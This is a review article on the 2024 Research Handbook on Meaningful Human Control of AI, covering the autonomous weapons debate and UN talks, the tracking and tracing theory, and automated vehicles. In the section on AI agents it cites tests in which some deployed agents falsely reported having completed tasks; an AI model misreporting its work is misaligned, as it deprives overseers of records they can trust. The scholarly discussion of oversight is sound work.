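# The Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems (2024)

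## The handbook and its origin in the weapons debate

Meaningful human control is human control of an automated system that is good enough for people to prevent harm and be fairly held accountable for it. The phrase came into use in the early 2010s, in a debate about weapons that pick their own targets. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and software that advises on decisions, but they disagree about what it requires. The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by Edward Elgar on 19 July 2024, covers these uses in sixteen chapters. Its six editors teach at Dutch and Italian universities. Giulio Mecacci, Jeroen van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio work on the ethics of technology, Daniele Amoroso on international law, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert on responsible AI and David Abbink on human-robot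 interaction.

After the introduction come three parts, each devoted to a discipline (philosophy and ethics, law and governance, design and engineering). Each of these parts has one chapter for each of four fields of application, so a reader can follow either a discipline or a field:

| Field | Philosophy and ethics | Law and governance | Design and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated mobility | 2. Nyholm | 6. Contissa | 10. Calvert, Johnsen and George |
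| Recommender and decision-support systems | 3. Haselager and Mecacci | 7. Juliane Beck and Burri | 11. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah |
| Cure and care | 4. Peeters | 8. Susanne Beck and colleagues | 12. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini |
| Military | 5. Devitt | 9. Bo | 13. Van Diggelen and colleagues |

The fourth part has three chapters on interdisciplinary and systemic perspectives. In the first, Ezio Di Nucci considers whether there can be too much control.

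Some chapters are only loosely connected to the main argument over definitions. Anco Peeters writes about care robots and treats meaningful human control as a way to help carers exercise their virtues. Ann Pendleton-Jullian rejects the usual split, in which people and machines each do what suits them best, and favours their coevolution. She proposes "worldbuilding", which means asking what-if questions until an imagined world is detailed enough to guide the design of future systems. Frank Flemisch and colleagues draw a bow-tie-shaped map of control that ranges from one person with one machine to organisations, societies and the global environment.

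In the opening chapter, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the editors (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) say they want to put many perspectives side by side, rather than unify the debate or defend one notion of control. That is a reasonable plan for a young field. The drawback is that two contributors can each describe a system as being under meaningful human control and mean different things, and the book offers no common test for deciding between them.

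### Article 36 and the two premises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The editors' examples are the Super aEgis II, a sentry robot, and possible future swarms of small armed drones. Starting in 2013, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, circulated a series of reports and policy papers on such weapons. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini note that earlier documents had referred to human control, but credit Article 36 with making it central to the discussion.

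The proposal rested on two premises. The first is that it is ethically and legally wrong to let a machine apply possibly lethal force without human control. The second is that some forms of human control are not enough. In a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without any clear awareness of what is going on. A human is involved, but they wrote that this is not human control in a substantive sense. Most governments could accept the first premise without changing much. The second premise is the reason for the word "meaningful", and it is more difficult because it rules out nominal control without specifying how much control is enough.

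Many states that had been reluctant to support a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons quickly embraced the idea of meaningful human control, and Abbink and colleagues give three reasons. Requiring control allows weapons some autonomy, as long as people can still control them. The idea is also easy to understand without technical training, so diplomats, soldiers and engineers could discuss it together. And governments could discuss what people should be able to do without settling the long-running dispute over what "automation", "autonomy" and "artificial intelligence" mean.

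The formula was easy to accept for these reasons, but also, to some extent, because it was vague. In 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute said that meaningful human control was better seen as an approach than as a solution. Ten years later, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter in a different handbook on warfare and AI, still described the notion as relatively indeterminate and difficult to put into practice.

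The editors also trace older ideas behind the phrase "meaningful human control". Philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for an act that God, physics, genes or upbringing determined. Present accounts of control draw directly on their theories of responsibility, including the account built on two conditions called tracking and tracing. Other thinkers feared that technology shapes society whatever individuals want, and the editors cite Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as an example. They conclude that the phrase now covers both a moral ideal, which concerns a person's control of a particular system and responsibility for it, and a political ideal, which concerns a society's control over the direction of its technology. A surgeon may have a great deal of control over a particular system while patients and regulators have little control over the direction of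 the technology.

### Responsibility gaps

Both ideals respond to the worry that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and it is hard to hold any person fairly responsible. Abbink and colleagues see several causes. Systems may act faster than a person can responsibly intervene. Deep neural networks are hard to understand even for the people who design them. Many parties with different interests build, sell, regulate and use a system, so each holds only part of the control. The editors cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car did not brake in time and the operator on board did not step in. Only the operator faced legal liability, although the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause, and the editors think the state regulator arguably shared the responsibility.

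Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had argued three years before the handbook, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that people use the term for four different problems:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody is fairly to blame for a harm. A delivery robot injures a child, say, though its designers, owner and supervisor all took reasonable care.
- A gap in moral accountability exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to those it affects, as when a doctor follows a program's diagnosis and cannot tell the patient why.
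- A gap in public accountability exists when officials cannot account for a decision to citizens. A welfare office that refuses a claim because of a score, and can give no grounds for the score, has this problem.
- A gap in active responsibility exists when people do not know, or lack the ability or motive to carry out, their duty to prevent harm. An engineer may tune a car's braking software without realising that its behaviour near schools is part of the job.

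The gaps need different remedies. A court that finds a culprit after a crash closes the first gap in that case but does not help the patient or the welfare claimant. Better training for engineers addresses the fourth gap but may leave the first open, since careful people can still build a system that does something nobody foresaw.

The editors also warn against overrating human control. A self-driving car cannot be drunk, for example, and some systems may be safer with less human intervention.

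### Control as a ground of legal responsibility

Tax law, company law, criminal law and the law of state responsibility all refer to control, for different purposes. Abbink and colleagues find that in each of them, being in control brings responsibilities. The person in control has a forward-looking duty to prevent harm and a backward-looking duty to answer for wrongful harm once it has happened. Meaningful human control involves both. It should keep people in a position to catch a system's mistakes, which is also the main purpose of "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act, and ensure that someone can fairly be held accountable afterwards.

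The editors reject the idea of naming a person as the controller of each system just so that somebody is always liable. Lawyers attach consequences to control, but they must first establish, by some independent criterion, that the person had it. If a supervisor had neither the time nor the information to stop a machine, declaring the supervisor "in control" only shifts the blame. The article *Humanity in War* identifies the same two dangers for autonomous weapons: either no one is accountable, or users are held responsible for outcomes they had little influence over.

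The editors also say that legal principles may help to choose the criteria for control in a new domain, and that "meaningful" is an openly normative word. But choosing criteria so that responsibility is assigned fairly is close to choosing them so that someone can be held responsible. Lawmakers and courts can keep the two apart if lawmakers set the standard beforehand, by asking what a person needs to prevent harm, and courts then check whether the person in the case had it.

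Marta Bo's chapter applies this link between control and responsibility to war crimes. According to the editors, Bo aims to show that an obligation to ensure meaningful human control over weapons already exists, at least under international criminal law. Much of the reasoning this requires is in Bo's earlier essay, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Bo expects few cases in which someone deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. More often, a person will recklessly or negligently fail to stop the weapon from doing so. Most national legal systems treat such an omission as equal to an act only if the person had a legal duty to act, and most also require that the person was able to act. Bo argues that this duty comes from the law of war. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must suspend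 the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. People who cannot follow or interrupt what a weapon is doing cannot fulfil that duty, so control is a precondition of the duty and of any fair punishment for neglecting it.

The argument is strong on fairness and weaker on existing law. In 2020 Bo concluded that states *should adopt* a treaty obligation, which is slightly at odds with the claim that they already have one, though a treaty might simply spell out what the duty of precaution implies. Bo also concedes that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has no general provision on crimes by omission. Bo reports one reading under which failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it reveals an intent to attack civilians, so a supervisor who was merely careless would not be guilty of one.

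States have also objected to the idea of a new duty. In September 2026 Türkiye told the United Nations expert group on these weapons that its references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Bo argues that the duty follows from law already in force, so this objection does not refute the argument, but it shows that at least one government reads that law more narrowly. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position in between, recorded in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It holds that existing law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. If that is right, there is an obligation of the kind Bo looks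 for, but a commander could meet it by setting tight limits before launch.

Finding the responsible person may be the harder problem in practice. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) traces errors in war to linked mistakes by people and machines, and concludes that accountability must cover the whole system they form. Bo's essay allows for this by spreading duties over several people at different stages of targeting, though each would still need the practical ability to act.

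### The UN talks in late 2026

The diplomatic talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument. The group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

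The draft kept much of the older idea under the new wording. It says that states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and make sure that it can be deactivated in time. Article 36 (2025), the organisation that introduced the original phrase, worked with the new one and called the link between legal compliance and human control central to the whole text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepts either term, provided that the instrument prohibits systems that inherently lack such control, which the draft did not clearly do. Others minded the change more, and the programme of side events that UNODA (2026), the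 UN's disarmament office, published for the final session includes one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

At that session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed a further change, to "control and human judgment", so that "human" qualified only the judgment. Britain welcomed this, arguing in the United Nations debate that human mechanisms are just one part of the controls an armed force needs. Israel said that people could easily read the earlier wording as a demand for ongoing control during an operation. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout. Singapore responded by pointing to air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to be tied to both nouns, but the request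 failed. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the chair's summary of it, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses the phrase "control and human judgment".

The substance had been weakened too. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), published by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports on a *Washington Post* investigation of the last day of talks. The newspaper found that American and Russian diplomats secured the deletion of requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. The last requirement is close to Article 36's original demand. Austria's delegate, without naming any country, likewise complained to the other parties that important paragraphs had been deleted and that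 a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute.

Only a minority of states oppose a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's text as it stood before those deletions, 70 of them parties to the convention, and 130 that support a binding instrument in general. These numbers mattered little at the parties' review conference in November, because decisions there require consensus. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the final night. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that, by half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. ABC News' *Nations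 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the parties will work on a possible accord until 2028, without a commitment to make its rules binding.

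## The tracking and tracing conditions

Much of the handbook relies on one theory of what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked to philosophical work on free will and responsibility for a definition that engineers and lawmakers could use.

### Guidance control

The theory starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their account, people are responsible for an act if they have "guidance control" over it. This means that the mechanism that led to the act, such as deliberation or habit, responds to reasons and is their own.

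*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises what responding to reasons involves. The mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. People with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and know that they should go out, but find it almost impossible because of their phobia. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.

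A mechanism can also respond to reasons without being the person's own, as in brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. To own it, the person must believe, based on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react to them morally. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result because they chose that method.

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for acts that have ordinary causes. This makes their theory easier to extend to machines than rival theories. If responsibility required a special human power to act free of causes, nobody would seem to be responsible for a decision left to a machine. And if nobody were ever responsible for anything, better design could not change that.

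Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then widen the mechanism through which a commander acts, so that it can include a weapon, its interface and its operators. This parallels the argument by some philosophers of mind that thinking extends beyond the brain to the tools people use. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

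### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room when Federer is about to win the Wimbledon final, comes back to see him serving at match point, and switches off, convinced that he is champion. While the fan is away, rain interrupts play and the channel starts showing last year's final, which is what the fan sees on returning. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so the fan's belief is true as well as reasonable. It is not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

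Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a system that must detect children at a military target. Let P be the statement that children are present. The system tracks P if both of these hold:

- If P were false, the system would not report that children are present.
- If P were true, the system would report that children are present.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. A broken sensor that always reports "no children" is right whenever the site is empty, but it fails the second test. The paper also describes an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies correctly, but it was tracking the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

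No real detector passes such tests in every imaginable situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Setting that threshold is partly a moral decision, since someone has to decide how often a weapon may fail to detect a child.

The system must also respond to its commanders' moral reasons. The commanders have a strong reason to hold fire while children are present. If the people at the site were instead young men carrying explosives, who might be a lawful target, the commanders' reasons would be different and the system should act differently. A weapon that detected the children perfectly and attacked anyway would fail the tracking condition.

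The tracking condition is demanding, but a machine can meet it without understanding morality. Its behaviour only has to vary with the relevant human reasons in the right way, and designers can sometimes achieve that by changing its surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet the condition if separate lanes keep them apart.

### Tracing

Philosophers speak of "tracing" when people are responsible for something because of what they did earlier. A driver who is too drunk to control a car is still responsible for a crash, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

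Complex machines involve more people. Airliners carry systems that make them swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. Pilots should check beforehand that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. But they also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility for an accident may trace back to one of these people who failed in their duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

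The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The tracing condition can fail even when nobody means any harm. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will be. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together they have the necessary understanding, but no single person has all of it. If the weapon still responds properly to the facts and to the commanders' reasons wherever they use it, it meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but nobody is well placed to notice an approaching failure.

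Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore see tracing as a way to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame. They also use it to judge a dispute about weapons. Some scholars insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Roorda replies that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance, but doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to consider, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could take it over.

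### From proximal to distal reasons

A single act usually has many reasons behind it. In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging these reasons on a scale from proximal (close to the act) to distal. Veluwenkamp quotes their example of a driver who wants a car to steer right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, in order to get home, in order to go to bed early, in order to do well at work. Proximal reasons tend to be simpler and closer to the act in time than distal reasons, such as the driver's ambitions at work. Laws and social norms express other people's distal reasons.

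Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule for conflicts between reasons. The car should respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should follow the most proximal. In their example, Lucy asks to drive manually and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish to drive conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

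The rule works for Lucy because her distal reason is also the more important one, but distal reasons are not always more important than proximal ones. A passenger who sees an injured cyclist has a proximal reason to stop, and a literal reading of the rule could let a distal plan to do well at work override that reason. Designers still have to decide which distal reasons deserve priority, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about this.

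### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into properties that a design team could work on. They arrived at four by brainstorming across engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
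2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, so that they do not work from conflicting pictures of the situation.
3. Each person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The moral operational design domain extends an idea from the car industry. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, such as types of road and weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which people judge the system's operation morally acceptable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used for nails. Kozlovski suggests that a car's moral limits might forbid driving across lawns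 except in an emergency.

One of their two test cases is software that scores job applicants from video interviews, based on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software computed a score. This system does badly against the list. The employer hopes for a more diverse workforce, but the software gives higher scores to applicants who resemble successful current staff, so its scoring may conflict with the employer's aim. A recruiter who receives only a list of names has little ability to correct the scores, and could not fairly take full responsibility for a rejection.

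The properties are more useful for finding such faults than for deciding where the moral limits should lie, which is still a question about whose values count. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), a later proposal for any field of application, sorts people and processes by how close they are to the technology, which helps a team see who is involved.

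### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons, but they give no general rule for whose. The relevant people may be operators, designers, lawmakers or others, depending on the case. They think a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not a driver's eccentric reading of either. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and disagree about whether a particular car meets it. The word "relevant" keeps much of the vagueness of "meaningful". In the theory's defence, a definition of control probably should not settle disputes about values, and under this one designers must at least say whose reasons they have chosen.

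A harder case is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon meets both conditions. It responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and to the features of the battlefield that the commander cares about. They answer the obvious objection by saying that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient. This conclusion also rightly places the blame on the commander, who deliberately broke the law.

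The reply is right about blame, but it weakens the tracking condition. Gaining an advantage by an unlawful attack is hardly a *moral* reason. If it counts anyway, a weapon can meet the tracking condition simply because its user knows its defects and does not mind them, and tracking then adds little to tracing.

### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Veluwenkamp argues that the theory is ambiguous about whether it means motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Proximal and distal reasons can each be of either kind.

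Later writers on tracking have mostly discussed intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on normative reasons. People with a severe addiction act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe it will give them a high. They lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons to stop. To be under control in the same sense, a system of people and machines must also respond to good reasons. On this reading, the wicked commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, although the commander is still to blame.

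The normative reading creates a new problem for those supporters of the theory who use tracking to work out who is responsible. They hold that if a car follows the driver's reasons, the driver is in control and answers for the result. But according to classical utilitarianism, and many other theories that judge acts by their consequences, moral reasons are agent-neutral. A fact that gives one person a reason to act gives everyone in the same circumstances that reason. The driver's reasons are then also the designer's reasons, so tracking them cannot single out either person.

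Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. One is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out several popular moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons and give up the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the third, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible and tracking only ensures that the system behaves as it should.

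*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers another answer, based on roles. A confidentiality rule may rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it binds a researcher as a member of a particular institution. If a system tracks the reasons that come with someone's role, it is clear whose reasons they are. Baum and colleagues admit that this restricts the theory to cases where such a person exists. It suits an office assistant better than a car whose behaviour has to reflect the interests of everyone on the road.

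A system that tracks normative reasons could also be paternalistic. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will lose a child's college fund. The addict has good reasons not to go, but few people would want the car to refuse. A moral operational design domain could address this by excluding passengers' choice of destination from what the car evaluates. Respect for people's choices could also count as a normative reason, but the car would then need a way to weigh it against the others.

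### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that even if everyone agreed on the relevant reasons, those reasons would often fail to show which option is best. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, and usually it does not.

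Kozlovski mainly criticises the scale of reasons. To rank reasons by a "proximity value", a system needs a common unit of measurement, and there may not be one. An officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages, for example, can negotiate or punish, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for a program to give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, because more computing power would not reveal a best response where none exists.

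The tracing condition also becomes harder to meet. If software recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, the doctor must be able to say why. Citing A's age or general health is not enough, because other facts favour B and the balance of reasons does not decide between them. The doctor would need to know what trade-off the designers built in.

The tracking condition can survive this objection if we read it less strictly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to relevant reasons, but they do not say that there is always one right response. Software that chose only among the acceptable options would arguably pass, but someone would still have to answer for how it chose. Kozlovski suggests that systems might detect such cases and pass them to a person, or adopt a method from the philosophy of choice. One such method is to pick a more precise version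 of a vague standard. Ruth Chang proposes another, in which people commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Kozlovski also considers a version of the theory that does not centre on reasons, but doubts that it would work for tracking. Passing the decision to a person seems best for organ transplants, where there is time to think and someone should take responsibility for the choice, but it would not help a car that has a second to react.

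### Can there be too much control?

The theory sets out what control requires, but not how much control people should want. Two chapters of the handbook address that question. Sven Nyholm's chapter on automated mobility discusses the dimensions of control and its value. Ezio Di Nucci's *Too Much Control* (2022) argues that writers on technology have overlooked the possibility of having too much control. Too much control can hinder de-escalation in war and shift blame and guilt onto patients in healthcare.

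The best answer to Di Nucci is that tracking and tracing do not require as much control as possible. A system can satisfy them without anyone operating it directly, and a patient who does not understand a device, or cannot act on what it shows, does not become responsible by receiving it. This deals with the crudest way of shifting blame, but it does not help patients who have been well trained to manage their own illness with such a device. They may meet the tracing condition, and making them carry the responsibility may still be unkind or bad medicine.

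### AI agents and distal reasons

The scale of reasons has recently been applied to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting it has a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, however, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern, but it cannot be seen in any single refusal. Similarly, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, yet end up circulating confidential work widely. In both cases the agent follows the leader's proximal reasons but acts against the distal ones.

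Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and occasional reviews of overall patterns are too coarse and may come too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want the leader to write a "normative agenda" in advance. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The leader then repeatedly inspects the agent's record and revises the agenda, because nobody can list all their distal reasons beforehand. Some people, for example, will discover how much they care about mentoring only when they see who was turned away.

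On this view, the leader must answer for harm within the scope of the role even if nobody could have foreseen it, because there was an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons, and the leader is to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. This closes one kind of responsibility gap, but it asks people to account for events they could not have predicted. The proposal covers one person in charge of one or more agents, but not yet groups of agents that negotiate with each other or several people who share oversight.

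Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can give an appearance of control without the substance. Their requirements make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. They also cite tests of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. This is a serious problem for a method that depends on reading the agent's record. Baum and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses should wait if developers cannot yet build agents whose conduct people can reliably inspect and correct.

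## Human control of automated vehicles

Many automated cars depend on a person who can take over when the automation fails. SAE International, a standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. At levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself, but the person must resume driving on request. At levels 4 and 5, no one has to be ready to take over.

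Drivers can be slow to take over from an automated vehicle. The handbook's tenth chapter, *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024), cites a study in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and about 722 metres in 26. The study looked at non-critical handovers, and most people would probably react faster in an emergency. But speed alone is a poor measure of a takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

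Better automation can make it harder for drivers to take control when needed. According to Calvert and colleagues, Uber's test drivers had to take control about once a mile in March 2017, while Waymo's had done so about once every 5,000 miles in 2016. Although these figures are dated, a driver who has done nothing for thousands of miles is still badly prepared when the car needs help.

### Blaming the driver

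Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowances for this. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time, then meets an unknown situation and requests that the driver, Robyn, take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control on 100-point scales. They also rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. Twelve participants failed the attention checks, leaving 238.

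Participants understood that distraction makes drivers less aware and less able to step in, but this hardly affected whom they blamed. In the fitted model, a ten-point drop in Robyn's rated ability changed Robyn's responsibility by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. Participants rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than attentive ones, but they blamed daydreamers no less than drivers who had chosen to read the news.

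Beckers and colleagues argue that people should not bear more responsibility than their ability to control the car justifies, and they call the mismatch a culpability gap. This stretches the term, which usually means that nobody can fairly be blamed, to cover cases where people blame someone who may be the wrong person.

Tracing supports some of the participants' judgments but not others. Drivers who open a news article have chosen to stop supervising, much as drunk drivers chose to drink, so blaming them is reasonable even if they could do nothing in the last seconds before a crash. This reasoning doesn't extend to drivers who daydream, because they didn't choose to stop supervising. Many participants answered that drivers accept the duty to supervise when they buy or use such a car, but accepting that duty doesn't enable drivers to keep their minds from wandering.

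One limit of the experiment is that most participants had little experience of these cars. Of the 250, 137 never drove one and 64 rarely did. They were also judging a made-up story, and nobody had told them how automation reduces attention. The published description of the long daydream gives its length as "a few seconds", although it was meant to last minutes, so the comparison of short and long distractions deserves little weight.

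### The Uber crash in Tempe

The same question arose in a real case when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe. The operator was supposed to monitor the car and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

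The case against the operator ended in a plea agreement, although the editors' introduction to the handbook refers to a "legal trial" that found only the operator liable. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The original charge was negligent homicide, according to the news site LAist. No jury therefore decided to what extent the operator could have prevented the death, or how much responsibility belonged to Uber.

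The car failed the tracking condition regardless of what the operator was doing, because everyone involved had a strong reason not to hit a pedestrian and the car did not brake in time. The tracing condition is harder to apply. The operator knew that the job was to supervise, and responsibility can trace back to the choice to watch a phone instead. But the condition also requires someone to understand the car's abilities and limits, and Uber's engineers and managers were better placed to do so. They had also given one person a monitoring task that people do badly. The criticism of the company's safety culture suggests that they took their own role too lightly. Responsibility plausibly traces to both the operator and the company, but the plea dealt only with the operator.

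### People, vehicles and roads

Calvert and colleagues look for remedies beyond the driver, starting with other kinds of transport. In 2018 there were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities, and they know of no major accident on these lines caused mainly by the automation. Metro operators keep people and other traffic off the tracks, fit double doors on platforms and watch the trains from control rooms. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after sensor faults triggered a new control system that the pilots did not know about. Operators on ships that hold their position automatically described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

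Calvert and colleagues conclude that control depends on the whole system, and they propose a framework that covers people, vehicles and infrastructure. Each has parts that are distal, or far from the act of driving, and parts that are proximal:

| | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| People | Policymakers and designers | Drivers |
| Vehicle | Vehicle law and the operational design domain | The goals and limits of the control software; driver assistance |
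| Infrastructure | Road design and traffic management centres | Traffic signals, signs and road markings |

Tracing starts with the people, who must understand the system and who put their reasons into vehicles and roads. Tracking concerns how well each vehicle or piece of infrastructure responds to those reasons. Calvert and colleagues admit that the exact position of some items is open to discussion.

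They summarise the designer's task in a schematic rule:

Reasons of the car's control system → human reasons + *b*

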